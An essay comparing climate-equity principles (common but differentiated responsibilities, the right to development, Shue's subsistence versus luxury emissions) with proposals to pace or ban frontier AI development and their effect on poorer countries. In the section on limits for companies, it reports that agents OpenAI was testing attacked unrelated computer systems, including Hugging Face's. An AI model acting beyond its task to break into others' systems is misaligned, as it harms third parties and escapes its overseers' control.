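# Climate Equity and the Right to Development as a Model for Disputes over AI Restraint

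## The climate fairness dispute and the proposals to restrain AI

Climate equity concerns who should cut greenhouse gas emissions, by how much, and at whose expense. Since the early 1990s, the governments of low- and middle-income countries have argued that the states that grew rich on coal, oil and gas should carry most of the burden, and that no climate rule should stop the others from developing. A similar dispute has now begun over artificial intelligence. Some scientists, companies and governments want AI restraint, meaning rules or agreements that slow, cap or ban the development of the most capable AI systems. Low- and middle-income countries build very few of those systems, and some of their ministers have begun to object to living under standards that others write.

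### Who owed what under the 1992 climate convention

Governments signed the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. It required every member, rich or poor, to count its emissions, draw up a national programme on climate change and report on both. Industrialised countries, listed in Annex I, also promised policies aimed at bringing their emissions back to 1990 levels by 2000, and the wealthiest of them promised money and technology to the poorer members. Under one article, how far poorer countries carry out their commitments depends on whether the richer ones deliver the money and technology. The same article describes development and the end of poverty as the poorer countries' "first and overriding priorities".

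The arrangement is based on the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), which holds that every state shares responsibility for the climate but that their duties vary in size. The 1992 texts give two grounds for the variation, which are how much a state has contributed to the damage and how much it is able to do about it. Both grounds usually assign larger duties to the same countries, but a state can be rich and have a short history of emissions. Not every state accepted both grounds. At Rio, the United States put on record that it would not read the principle as an admission of liability.

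Poorer countries insisted on CBDR because an equal cut in emissions would have held back their development. The industrialised world had emitted most of the carbon dioxide that people had added to the air, and the average person in a poorer country still emitted very little. A cap at current levels would have limited the power stations a government could build for millions of citizens who had no electricity. The countries that adopted the convention accepted in its preamble that poorer countries' share of emissions would grow as they met their social and development needs.

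The principle caused problems in later climate negotiations that are relevant to any proposal to use the climate model for AI. Jared Perlo's *After Paris* (2025), a comparison of climate and AI summits, recounts how the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding cuts for industrialised countries only, so China joined without having to cut anything. American politicians objected that caps at home would cripple their economy while China went on burning coal. The United States never ratified the protocol, and in Perlo's judgement that refusal nearly made it fail. Countries still dispute who counts as a developing country, and in 2023 the US House of Representatives voted unanimously that China should not. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each state sets its own target, and the main emission pledges are not binding. allAfrica's *Guterres Laments COP31 Outcome, Urges Climate Justice From Barbados* (2026)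 reports that the latest round of talks, COP31 in Antalya in November 2026, ended without an overarching agreement.

### The AI terms

Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run AI systems. It is bulky and countable, unlike ideas or code. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a draft treaty, Aaron Scher (2025) says that a single H100, a common AI chip, draws about as much power as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. The supply chain is also very narrow, and most plans for AI restraint rely on this. Nvidia designs a large part of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes many of them, and the Dutch company ASML supplies key machines to the factories. Scher guesses that around three plants in the world produce all the central components.

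General AI can do many kinds of task, while narrow AI does one, such as forecasting the weather or finding tumours in scans. Frontier AI means the most capable general systems at a given time. A model at the frontier two years ago is an ordinary product today, and a country barred from the frontier would still have older models that were once there. Superintelligence, which the strictest proposals aim to prevent, is general AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything.

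An open-weight model has files that anyone can download and run. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can raise the price, cut off a country or withdraw the service, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have already copied. This makes open-weight models attractive to governments that distrust foreign suppliers, but it also worries people who want to restrain AI.

### Limits on a few companies

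The mildest proposals concern the handful of companies that train frontier models. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of those companies, called for slower gains in capability so that safety work could keep up. He had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because people could learn little about the dangers of AI from the weak models of the time, but two developments changed his view. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. And a swarm of agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

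Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, so that the evaluators could check the company's promises and report incidents. Anthropic immediately committed to doing this. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law impedes coordination. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Training would continue under this kind of pacing, but Amodei hopes to gain perhaps an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

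By November the plan had grown into an outline for legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for a law requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and, to some extent, pace the frontier itself. He rejects a stop or a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

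A country with no frontier company would have almost nothing to comply with under such a scheme, but it might still have reason to complain. Amodei presents the United States keeping its lead as a merit of coordinated pacing, and the November essay places talks with China alongside "holding the line on export controls", the licensing rules that govern where advanced chips may go. This may reassure readers in Washington, but readers in New Delhi or Nairobi could take it as a promise that countries' relative positions in AI will stay as they are.

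Pacing is also not yet a rule that anyone could enforce. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Anton Leicht and Scott Singer (2026) note that the industry has not agreed whether "paced" development means a ceiling on what models can do, a limit on the compute that goes into new ones, or a division of resources between serving today's models and building tomorrow's. Even with an agreed definition, somebody has to check compliance, and the government has to permit the coordination and deal with defectors. Nearly 1,400 employees of frontier companies have signed a statement asking for the tools to do this, but Singer calls the science of verification nascent.

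The American government preferred voluntary commitments to binding rules. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

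In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Anthony Aguirre (2026), who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI, calls on every country to license AI companies, hold them and their executives liable for serious harm, halt recursive self-improvement, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. This proposal is harder to place than others because every state would act, but the people who had to change their conduct would work at very few firms. A poorer country would be enforcing the restrictions, and it would give up the products it turned away.

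### Limits on every state

Treaty bans are different because their proponents think a single gap would defeat them. The draft that Scher described in August 2025, then still in progress, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. Its staff think superintelligence would threaten everyone alive, wherever it was built, so in their view the treaty has to cover the globe.

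The proposed treaty has sixteen articles. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would ban the largest training runs and monitor medium-sized ones. States would gather their AI chips into facilities that the agency could monitor, and it would track new chips from the factory. The treaty would also outlaw research into better AI methods, since limiting chips alone would not stop algorithms from improving. Scher admits that this research ban would be hard to verify. Any state that suspected a hidden data centre could demand an inspection, and the measures against violators range from sanctions to the destruction of infrastructure.

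This would reach well into poorer countries. Scher sets the threshold for reportable hardware at about eight H100s, which cost a few hundred thousand dollars and which a good university laboratory in Nairobi or Dhaka might own. A country could not escape by declining to join either, because the drafters have asked what members should do in that case. However, Scher's example of a workable rule lets people run existing models and do small experiments. That leniency depends on nobody having yet trained a dangerous model. If somebody has, the rule must be stricter, and the condition looks less secure after the incidents of 2026 than it did when Scher spoke.

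PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants a treaty signed by all UN member states. Large training runs and deployments would need approval from a new agency. Developers could train general systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, only if they could guarantee safety. Products on sale in 2026 passed that threshold long ago, so a treaty signed today would need a new threshold. The proposal exempts narrow AI, such as image recognition for cancer diagnosis.

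A less noticed part of the PauseAI text, which suggests limits on publishing training methods and on advances in hardware, may matter more to poorer countries. The group suggests these limits because the cost of training a model of given ability keeps falling, and it foresees that a dangerous one could eventually be trained for a few thousand dollars. Falling costs also bring AI within reach of people with little money, so the cheaper it becomes, the further down the income scale such a ban has to extend to work at all.

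More than 60 civil-society organisations and experts have also called for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. Because the moratorium would be global, this demand is closer to the treaties than to company pacing.

None of these proposals is law, so the fairness dispute over AI restraint is for now about drafts. No agreement obliges poorer countries to forgo advanced AI. Export controls do limit what some countries can buy, but states impose them on their own exporters and do not ask foreign governments to renounce anything. On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking member states to begin discussions on a framework for AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

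### How governments reacted in autumn 2026

China was the first to respond, and within days of Amodei's September essay its foreign ministry dismissed the calls for pacing as fearmongering. Leicht and Singer link this to fierce opposition in Beijing to any American attempt to contain China's economic development. That objection resembles the old climate complaint, though China has frontier AI companies of its own. Singer thinks the position could change once Chinese firms see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

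The leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, met in New Delhi in the same weeks. Their declaration covered access, safety, security and cooperation on AI, with particular attention to the Global South, but did not restrain frontier development. Xi Jinping used the meeting to propose joint work on open-source AI. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning*, the Indian columnist Mithun MK (2026) considered the meeting a missed chance and urged India to seek a temporary pause with outside inspection and a fixed review date. But MK argued that a pause "would merely freeze the existing hierarchy" without wider access, public computing and systems in local languages, and many poorer countries would probably set the same condition.

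That column disagreed with Indian policy, which has other priorities. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) said that India is not yet advancing the frontier, so wider adoption and its consequences are the more immediate concern. The foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told a meeting of Global South countries in New York that AI must not create new divides, according to Hindustan Times' *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South* (2026). Neither remark is a demand for the right to build frontier models.

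AI took up much of that week at the UN General Assembly. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) counts 135 leaders who raised concerns about it, up from three in 2017. On 21 September Norway and Finland led a group of 22 signatories, among them the presidents of Kenya and South Africa, in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. The signatories want mandatory testing before companies release a model, shared reporting of serious incidents, and consideration of whether an international institution is needed to set standards and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. They want to do this "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". The text does not commit anyone to slow down. South Africa and the United Arab Emirates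 signed although both belong to BRICS, so the bloc's silence on restraint does not reflect the position of every member. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reports that the number of countries had reached 26 by 25 September, with the United States and China still absent.

In his last address to the UN General Assembly as Secretary-General, Guterres asked for "responsible pacing". Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, and elsewhere called fears about AI a hoax. Despite his position, the heads of the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council the next day and asked for international cooperation and common testing standards.

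The Security Council session also gave poorer countries their clearest hearing. As Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, said developing countries could not merely use technology designed elsewhere or receive norms they had too small a part in making. Khalilur Rahman of Bangladesh, who chaired the debate, asked who designs AI, who benefits, who bears the risks and who answers for harm.

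Guterres explicitly compared AI with climate change and said that developing nations should have an equal voice on both problems. That would give them a part in making decisions, but it would not settle who pays or who may carry on while others stop, which is what the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) addresses. A country could gain an equal voice and still face exactly the same limits as the United States.

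*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) describes a Paris declaration of 9 November in which governments and AI companies promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings of serious incidents. Two weeks later, Guterres and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where Guterres had lamented the collapse of COP31 the day before. Guterres wanted states to develop a framework within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Mottley said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give each country a basic level of compute, and backed an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They did not have to say what should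 happen if the demands for more AI and for safer AI conflict.

### Who has invoked CBDR for AI

At least one coalition has already invoked the climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) by name in the debate over AI. On 3 July 2026, two networks of southern civil-society groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, addressed the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), they asked the Dialogue to apply CBDR "in international AI cooperation". They also demanded an end to what they call AI extractivism, action against corporate impunity, fairer rules for data, and investment in public compute for the world.

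The groups say that a few American and Chinese corporations hold over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity, while people in the South provide poorly paid labour for training models, as well as minerals, land, energy and water. If these premises support any conclusion, it is that the corporations and their home governments owe something, such as money, compute or a share of control. The premises do not justify letting a poorer country train a frontier model while a treaty forbids others to do so, and the groups' five demands include no such exemption.

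Helping poorer countries is easy to confuse with exempting them from limits, because in climate politics the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) covered both. It committed rich countries to help, and under the Kyoto Protocol it exempted poorer ones from binding emissions cuts. An AI agreement could include the help without the exemption. It might have to, if Scher is right that superintelligence built in an exempt country would endanger everyone just as much.

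### Testing a climate claim against AI

Applying a poorer country's claim about climate fairness to AI requires a fact about AI comparable to the one that supports the claim about climate. For example, the claim that early industrialisers should cut emissions first rests on chemistry as much as on morals. Much of the carbon dioxide from a century-old factory is still in the air, and it has used up room for emissions that a latecomer might have wanted. To make the same claim about AI, somebody has to show what the early developers used up, or what harm they caused that is still accumulating.

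The Kyoto exemption mattered because every country produces emissions, so exempt countries could undo others' cuts by burning coal. Perlo doubts that India, Russia or Brazil will ever account for as large a share of frontier AI as they do of emissions, because so few countries hold the compute. Exempting most poorer countries from AI limits would therefore do little at present to weaken the limits or to benefit those countries. China is the obvious exception, and the Kyoto Protocol also broke down over China's exemption.

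The claim that limits must not block development depends on how much poor countries need what is being limited. In 1992 nobody seriously doubted that they needed more energy, but how much they need frontier AI is far less settled. The World Bank has said that AI could bring developing countries a century of development in a decade if they close their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund estimates the gain for sub-Saharan Africa at about 4% of the economy over ten years. These figures cover different groups of countries, and neither isolates what frontier models would add to existing AI, which is all that most restraint proposals would take away.

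## The right to development and the difference between necessities and luxuries

Poorer countries cite both need and a right to development when they argue against climate limits. The main text behind the claimed right is the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Right to Development* (1986). If the right covers advanced AI, a treaty that bars a country from building or using it needs a much stronger defence than an ordinary safety standard does.

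### What the 1986 Declaration promises

Under Article 1, "every human person and all peoples" may take part in, contribute to and enjoy economic, social, cultural and political development. Mussi (2026) recounts in *The Draft International Covenant on the Right to Development* that this wording was a compromise between northern governments, which thought all human rights belonged to individuals, and southern ones, which wanted a right that belonged to peoples. The difference could matter for AI because a government might invoke its people's collective right to oppose an AI treaty that most of its citizens would welcome.

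States owe nearly all the duties under the Declaration. Each must make policies that steadily improve the well-being of its whole population and share the gains fairly. States must also cooperate to remove obstacles to development, and Article 4 describes this cooperation as essential to giving developing countries the means they need. However, the Declaration does not specify how much help is owed or what kind. Subedi, in *Declaration on the Right to Development*, a 2021 UN legal note, reads the text as letting states make claims on one another, but finds no clear statement of what they would then have to do. Article 8 comes closest to listing what the right includes. It covers access to basic resources, education, health services, food, housing and employment, and a fair distribution of income, but does not mention any technology.

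The General Assembly adopted the Declaration by 146 votes to 1. The United States voted against it, and eight countries abstained, including Japan, the United Kingdom and West Germany. Such declarations are not legally binding, but the right has more force in Africa, where the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights of 1981 makes it a treaty obligation. In 2009 the commission that oversees the charter considered the case of the Endorois, a community that Kenya had moved off its ancestral land. Mussi reports that the commission held that a state violates the right if it fails on either the process of development or the outcome.

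A rule about process is easy to apply to AI. A treaty that a few rich states drafted alone would break such a rule even if it took nothing useful away from anyone else. The Congolese foreign minister made this kind of complaint at the Security Council.

Supporters of the right want to turn the Declaration into a treaty, and a UN working group finished a draft covenant in July 2023. According to Mussi, the covenant would require states to refrain from acts that directly harm the right to development, and the official commentary extends this to foreseeable harm abroad. A government could cite that clause against an AI ban. But states would also have to avoid decisions that compromise the ability of present and future generations to develop, and defenders of the ban could cite that requirement in reply. A panel of experts could review complaints that states had failed to cooperate, but it could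 not punish the states.

The covenant may be a long way off. On 13 November 2024 a General Assembly committee voted 129 to 25, with 30 abstentions, to pass a resolution that took note of the draft, according to the Third World Network. The Global Policy Forum recorded that Chile abstained because it wanted a broader consensus and "total clarity" about the content of the right. Governments were negotiating the text in New York in 2025, according to GCHRAGD's *Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development* (2025), and in June 2026 Mussi still considered its future uncertain.

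### How the right entered the climate treaties

Governments brought the right to development into environmental politics at the 1992 Rio summit. Principle 3 of the Rio Declaration calls for fulfilling the right so as to equitably meet the developmental and environmental needs of present and future generations. Subedi notes that the United States objected in a separate statement to calling development a right.

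The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) has weaker wording. Article 3.4 begins, "The Parties have a right to, and should, promote sustainable development." This right belongs to states, not people, and a right to promote development is less than a right to have it. *Sustainable Development and the Search for a Better Environment, a Better World* (Eejima, 1999) includes the convention among three Rio texts that contain right-to-development provisions, but it would be hard to get an exemption from emissions limits based on the opening sentence of Article 3.4 alone.

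The rest of the paragraph is more useful to poorer countries. It says that climate policies should suit each country's conditions and fit its development plans, because a country needs economic development before it can do much about the climate. Countries also need economic development before they can do much about AI safety. The South Centre's *Input to the Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development* (2025), from a policy organisation of developing countries, observes that low- and middle-income countries generally lack the means to regulate AI systems, most of which they import. A state with no trained inspectors, for example, can do little to enforce a treaty on data centres.

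A government that cites Article 3.4 against limits also has to address Article 3.3. Under Article 3.3, states should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone precautions against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Advocates of AI restraint make much the same argument about superintelligence.

The strongest language on development is in the preambles, which carry less legal weight. The preamble of the UNFCCC records that developing countries' energy consumption "will need to grow". Depledge (2019), in *Pocket Guide to the UNFCCC*, explains that preambles often contain provisions that some countries wanted in the binding articles but could not get everyone to accept. The eleventh preambular paragraph of the 2015 Paris Agreement includes the right to development itself, alongside the right to health and the rights of indigenous peoples, migrants and children. Under it, states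 acting on climate change should "respect, promote and consider their respective obligations" on these matters. The word "respective" leaves each state with whatever obligations it already had, so a government that never accepted a right to development took on very little by signing.

### Subsistence, luxury and the cost to the poor

The treaties do not settle which emissions a poor country may insist on. The philosopher Henry Shue proposed a test in *Subsistence Emissions and Luxury Emissions* (1993). Some economists wanted to cut emissions wherever it cost least, but Shue objected that this ignored what the emissions were for. Burning fuel to cook dinner meets a vital need in a way that heating a swimming pool does not. A University of Edinburgh account of a later talk by Shue defines subsistence emissions as those necessary to secure the basic right to subsistence, and luxury emissions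 as those beyond that.

Shue's later paper *Subsistence protection and mitigation ambition* explains that the distinction between subsistence and luxury emissions was meant to protect people who could afford only fossil fuels. Under cap-and-trade, a government limits total emissions and lets companies buy and sell the permits. Shue worried that richer buyers would push up the price until the poorest could no longer afford energy. The distinction applies to emissions, not countries, so a rich household in Lagos has luxury emissions and a poor one in Ohio has subsistence emissions.

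Some forms of AI restraint could price people out in the same way. If a treaty capped the total number of AI chips, companies would bid up the price of using them, and advertisers would probably outbid a rural health service. A cap on large training runs might lower the price, because it would free chips to run existing models. Shue's original worry is therefore a reason to choose one kind of limit over another, but little reason to have no limit.

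A country could secure subsistence for everyone and still be very poor. In *The Moral Challenge of Dangerous Climate Change* (2014), the philosopher Darrel Moellendorf proposed a more demanding standard, the anti-poverty principle. Under this principle, policies should not impose costs on the poor that worsen the prospects of ending poverty if another policy would spare them those costs. If every available policy would worsen those prospects, the principle does not forbid all of them. It also covers the costs of climate change itself, so a government cannot satisfy it by doing nothing about emissions.

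Philosophers still disagree about how far to shield the poor from the costs of cutting emissions now that clean energy is cheaper. *Justifying subsistence emissions, past and present*, a commentary on Shue, examines whether the distinction between necessities and luxuries can still justify this protection.

### The development argument, premise by premise

The climate argument of poorer countries has three premises and a conclusion:

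1. People in poverty have a claim to escape it.
2. They cannot escape it without more energy.
3. The energy they can afford comes from fossil fuels.
4. Limits that keep fossil fuels from them are therefore unjust, unless somebody supplies a substitute.

An argument of the same form against AI restraint would go like this:

1. People in poverty have a claim to escape it.
2. They cannot escape it without advanced AI.
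3. The AI that would help them enough has to come from frontier systems.
4. Limits that keep frontier systems from them are therefore unjust, unless somebody supplies a substitute.

The claim to escape poverty is as strong in disputes over AI restraint as it is in disputes over climate. The claim belongs to poor people, so a government or company can invoke it only to the extent that it is acting for them. A wealthy Gulf state that wants to train its own frontier model cannot justify doing so by citing poverty in Bangladesh.

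The premise that people need advanced AI to escape poverty is weak because it is a forecast, and no country has yet grown rich through frontier AI. The equivalent claim about energy had a long record behind it, since every rich country uses a lot of energy. South Korea, for example, escaped poverty within living memory by using power stations, schools and factories.

No country has yet grown rich on AI, but forecasts that some will could still be right. In 1780 no country had grown rich on steam power, and a lasting ban on steam engines would have left later generations much poorer, though nobody could have proved it at the time. If AI systems come to do most skilled work, future growth may depend on having good ones. A country restricted to older models could then lose the industries, such as software and call centres, through which it hoped to grow. The World Bank's hope of a century of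 development in a decade is a forecast of this kind.

But how much a country would lose depends on what everyone else is allowed to do. If the limit binds all states, a poor country gives up a possible gain but does not fall behind a rival with better machines. If the limit lets the United States keep its lead, as Amodei's pacing plan is meant to, the poor country could give up the gain and fall behind as well. The length of the limit also matters. It is hard to describe the year or two that Amodei hopes for as denying anyone development, though people would still die because of the delay if the next models turned out to cure diseases.

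Even if future growth depends on AI, a right to development is not a right to any particular technology. Article 8 of the Declaration covers things such as health, schooling and work, and a country that can get these in other ways has no grievance about losing one way of getting them. Poorer countries never established a right to coal. They argued that coal was the energy they could afford, and that argument weakens as clean energy gets cheaper.

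Fossil fuels had one legal advantage over AI. Under Article 1 of the Declaration, peoples have full sovereignty over their natural wealth and resources. That plainly includes the coal under their soil, but a trained model is not a natural resource. The South Centre argues for sovereignty over data, but that would better support a claim to payment for the data than a claim to train a dangerous model on it.

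The reply about particular technologies has a limit. A village would take little comfort in being told that it has a right to a clinic but not to electricity. Electricity is a particular technology too, but so much else depends on it that denying it amounts to denying development. If general AI became that basic, the distinction between the goal and the tool would no longer hold. Nobody can yet show that it has, so the fair response to the forecast that it will is probably to include a review date in any limit, and to loosen the limit or pay for alternatives if the forecast starts to come true.

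The remaining premise, that the useful AI has to come from frontier systems, looks doubtful at present. The South Centre's own examples are what it calls "Small AI", cheap programs that run on everyday devices. Health workers have piloted them for tuberculosis screening in India and maternal care on remote Pacific islands, often without broadband. It is less clear whether tools like these could support a whole economy.

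### When the activity endangers other people

Rights usually stop where an activity seriously harms others. Article 9 of the Declaration rules out any right to acts "aimed at" violating human rights, but this does little to address unintended harms, such as a power station contributing to the flooding of an island or a laboratory losing control of an AI system. The preamble of the UNFCCC is more relevant because it pairs each state's sovereign right to exploit its resources with a responsibility not to damage the environment of other states. Shue (2015), in *Share Benefits and Burdens Equitably*, calls it archaic to think that sovereignty lets a state ignore the vital interests of people far away or not yet born.

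Some philosophers have tried to protect the poor by proposing a human right to a minimum amount of emissions. Tim Hayward, in an article published by the Carnegie Council (2007), considers this a mistake because if people have a right to an adequate environment, they cannot also have a right to pollute it. On this view, the poor have a claim to subsistence, which may sometimes excuse emissions, but no claim to the emissions themselves.

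It is surprisingly hard to explain why some emissions are excusable. The philosopher Chad Vance points out that if driving for fun is wrong because carbon dioxide harms people, then cooking and breathing should be wrong too, since they release the same gas. Yet most people think cooking is permissible. The difference must come from the need to cook or the lack of an alternative.

Climate scholars deal with the conflict by proposing that the rich give up luxuries first, so that the poor can burn fuel to meet their needs until clean energy replaces it. This works because the atmosphere can absorb a limited amount of carbon dioxide before the damage becomes severe. If the drafters of the strictest AI treaties are right, no amount of uncontrolled superintelligence is tolerable, so restraint by others would not make it safe for a poor country to build it. Lesser dangers, such as AI help with cyberattacks,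 may leave more room for exceptions.

The people at risk include the poor, and in climate talks this divided the poorer countries. Depledge recounts that during the Kyoto negotiations the Alliance of Small Island States urged a limit of 20 centimetres on sea-level rise, and that the most vulnerable countries later asked for a warming limit of 1.5°C when others had settled on 2°C. These countries also wanted to develop, but could not do so if the sea flooded their land. Something similar may be happening with AI, since the presidents of Kenya and South Africa have signed the call for control of frontier models.

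Poorer countries have also accepted, at least on paper, that the dangers of an AI system can outweigh the case for access to it. The South Centre's submission cites a 2024 General Assembly resolution in which all 193 UN members agreed that states should avoid or stop using AI systems that pose undue risks to human rights. The South Centre wants governments to prohibit systems for sensitive public decisions, such as those in criminal justice, if nobody can guarantee that they comply with human rights law. It also asks for technology transfer without restrictive conditions on use, so it evidently considers wider access compatible with some bans.

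The 1986 Declaration contains a precedent for restraint. In Article 7, the UN General Assembly called for general disarmament under international control, with the savings going to development. It did not regard giving up weapons as a loss to poorer countries. Much of the disagreement about AI depends on whether a frontier system is more like a weapon or a power station, since a right to development gives a country a serious claim to a power station but not to a bomb. The question is hard to settle because the same model can design a vaccine and help an attacker break into a hospital's computers.

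Work on how the right applies to AI has only just started. A UN expert body discussed a draft study on this in New York on 22 April 2026, according to the Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Expert Panelist for UN Study on AI, Cultural Rights*. Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, cite CBDR as a precedent for matching a state's duties to its capabilities. That precedent is a good reason to give a poor state more time and money to set up a testing institute, but not to let a laboratory there skip the tests.

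### A clinic, a language and a prestige project

The development argument is easiest to make for a clinic that uses a phone to screen for tuberculosis. Article 8 includes health services, and Shue would surely count this use as subsistence. AI restraint also threatens this use least, because PauseAI exempts narrow systems and Scher's version of a treaty lets people keep running existing models.

Suppose instead that the nurse relies on a general assistant from a foreign company, and a treaty blocks the next version. Shue's distinction is harder to apply here than to carbon. Every use of coal power adds its own emissions, so separating necessary uses from frivolous ones also separates the emissions they cause. One more question to an existing AI model adds very little danger. Those who want restraint say most of the danger comes when a company trains a more capable model, which nurses, advertisers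 and criminals will all then use. The nurse's need is a strong reason to keep the current assistant available and cheap, but it is a reason to train the next one only if the current one fails patients in ways that the next would fix and a safer tool would not.

A national language model falls somewhere between a necessity in Shue's sense and a luxury. Few people would die without one, but the Declaration covers cultural as well as economic development, and language can also matter for health. The South Centre, for example, describes voice-based diagnostic tools in Indigenous languages in Peru. Many teams could adapt an open-weight model with modest compute, and most proposals would allow this. Scher's treaty would require them to report a cluster of about eight H100 chips, which seems reasonable. PauseAI's limit on general models more powerful than GPT-4 could stop them. Foreign companies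 could then be required to support the language in their own models, but this would not satisfy a government that wants its schools and courts to depend on a model it controls.

The last case is a poor country that wants to train a frontier model for prestige. The project is a luxury even though the country's citizens are poor. If anything, their poverty makes the project worse, because a government has a duty under Article 2 of the Declaration to pursue the well-being of its whole population.

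Few governments would admit to wanting their own frontier laboratory for prestige. They would say that they cannot trust a foreign supplier that might cut them off, and some would be right. That is a reasonable complaint about power, and guaranteed access or a share in controlling the models might address it without adding another dangerous laboratory. The distinction between necessities and luxuries also has to apply to the companies already at the frontier. Under Shue's rule, the rich give up their luxuries first, so a treaty would be unjust if it closed a laboratory in Brasília but let a Californian company keep training more powerful models to sell better advertising, even if the Brazilian project was also a luxury.

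## Development or only access: what AI restraint would take from poorer countries

Most poorer countries have no frontier laboratory for a treaty to close. What they could lose under AI restraint is usually something else, and the size of the loss depends on which of these it is:

- building frontier models, which means training the most capable general systems at home
- hosting compute, which means having large data centres on national soil, whoever owns them
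- using today's models, through a foreign company's service or by running a downloaded copy
- using the better models that companies would otherwise release later
- growth that spreads from richer economies through cheaper imports, new medicines or foreign investment, and can reach people who never touch an AI system

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* similarly distinguishes between adopting existing AI, adapting it to local needs and advancing the frontier. Adapting usually means training an existing model further on local material, such as clinic records or text in Yoruba. Adapting counts here as a use of today's models, although it takes some chips and skilled people.

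### Three designs of restraint

Proposals for AI restraint follow roughly three designs. The first caps the size of training runs and leaves current models in use, as in Scher's example of a workable rule. The second lets training continue more slowly, with safety checks between stages, which is close to what Amodei wants. The third and harshest would also withdraw general systems that people already use. Neither Scher nor PauseAI asks for exactly that, though either plan could move toward it.

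| What a country might lose | Cap on larger training runs | Slower, staged advance | Ban that withdraws existing systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building frontier models | Lost above the cap, for every country | Still allowed, with tests to pass | Lost |
| Hosting compute | Mostly kept, with monitoring | Kept | Largely lost, since general AI fills most new data centres |
| Using today's models | Kept | Kept | Lost, apart from copies that nobody can recall |
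| Using better future models | Mostly lost while the cap lasts | Delayed, perhaps by a year or two | Lost |
| Growth from richer economies | Continues, but only from what current models can do | Delayed | Shrinks, and some gains reverse |

The cap is less severe than it looks if companies can still improve models without larger training runs, for example by giving them better tools. Scher's ban on research into better AI methods would prevent much of that improvement.

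Only the ban would take away something people already have. It would reduce use most in rich countries, where nearly 25% of internet users had adopted ChatGPT by April 2025, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income ones, according to the World Bank. But people in poorer countries may find the service harder to replace. A Kenyan who loses a chatbot's medical advice, for example, may have nobody else to ask. Kenya has two doctors for every 10,000 people and the United States has 37, according to the economist Daniel Björkegren in *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few*.

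Hosting is harder to judge. A clinic in Malawi can use a data centre in Ireland, so a country that lost its data centres could still use AI. It would lose some control, because its courts and police have no power over machines abroad. The effect of Scher's treaty on poorer countries would depend on where its monitored chip facilities were. If they were all in a few large states, the treaty would make permanent an arrangement that now results only from the market.

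### Who can build

Very few countries could use a right to build frontier models. The World Bank finds that only a handful of companies in a few countries can afford to train the leading models. These companies expect to spend more on AI infrastructure in 2026 than the annual output of many countries. Of the 17 leading listed AI companies the World Bank identified at the end of 2025, eleven are American, two Chinese, two South Korean, one Taiwanese and one Dutch. Several of them make chips or machinery and don't train frontier models. The best-known private AI companies are also mostly in the United States and China.

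The southern civil-society networks estimate that a few American and Chinese corporations own over 90% of compute. A data centre in São Paulo that belongs to an American company would count as American, so the figure is a better guide to who controls compute than to where the machines are.

The lead also tends to grow. Skilled researchers attract investors, whose money pays for research and new companies, which attract more researchers. The World Bank concludes that building frontier models is not a realistic near-term goal for most developing countries. A cap on frontier training would therefore take away very little that Malawi or Bangladesh was about to have.

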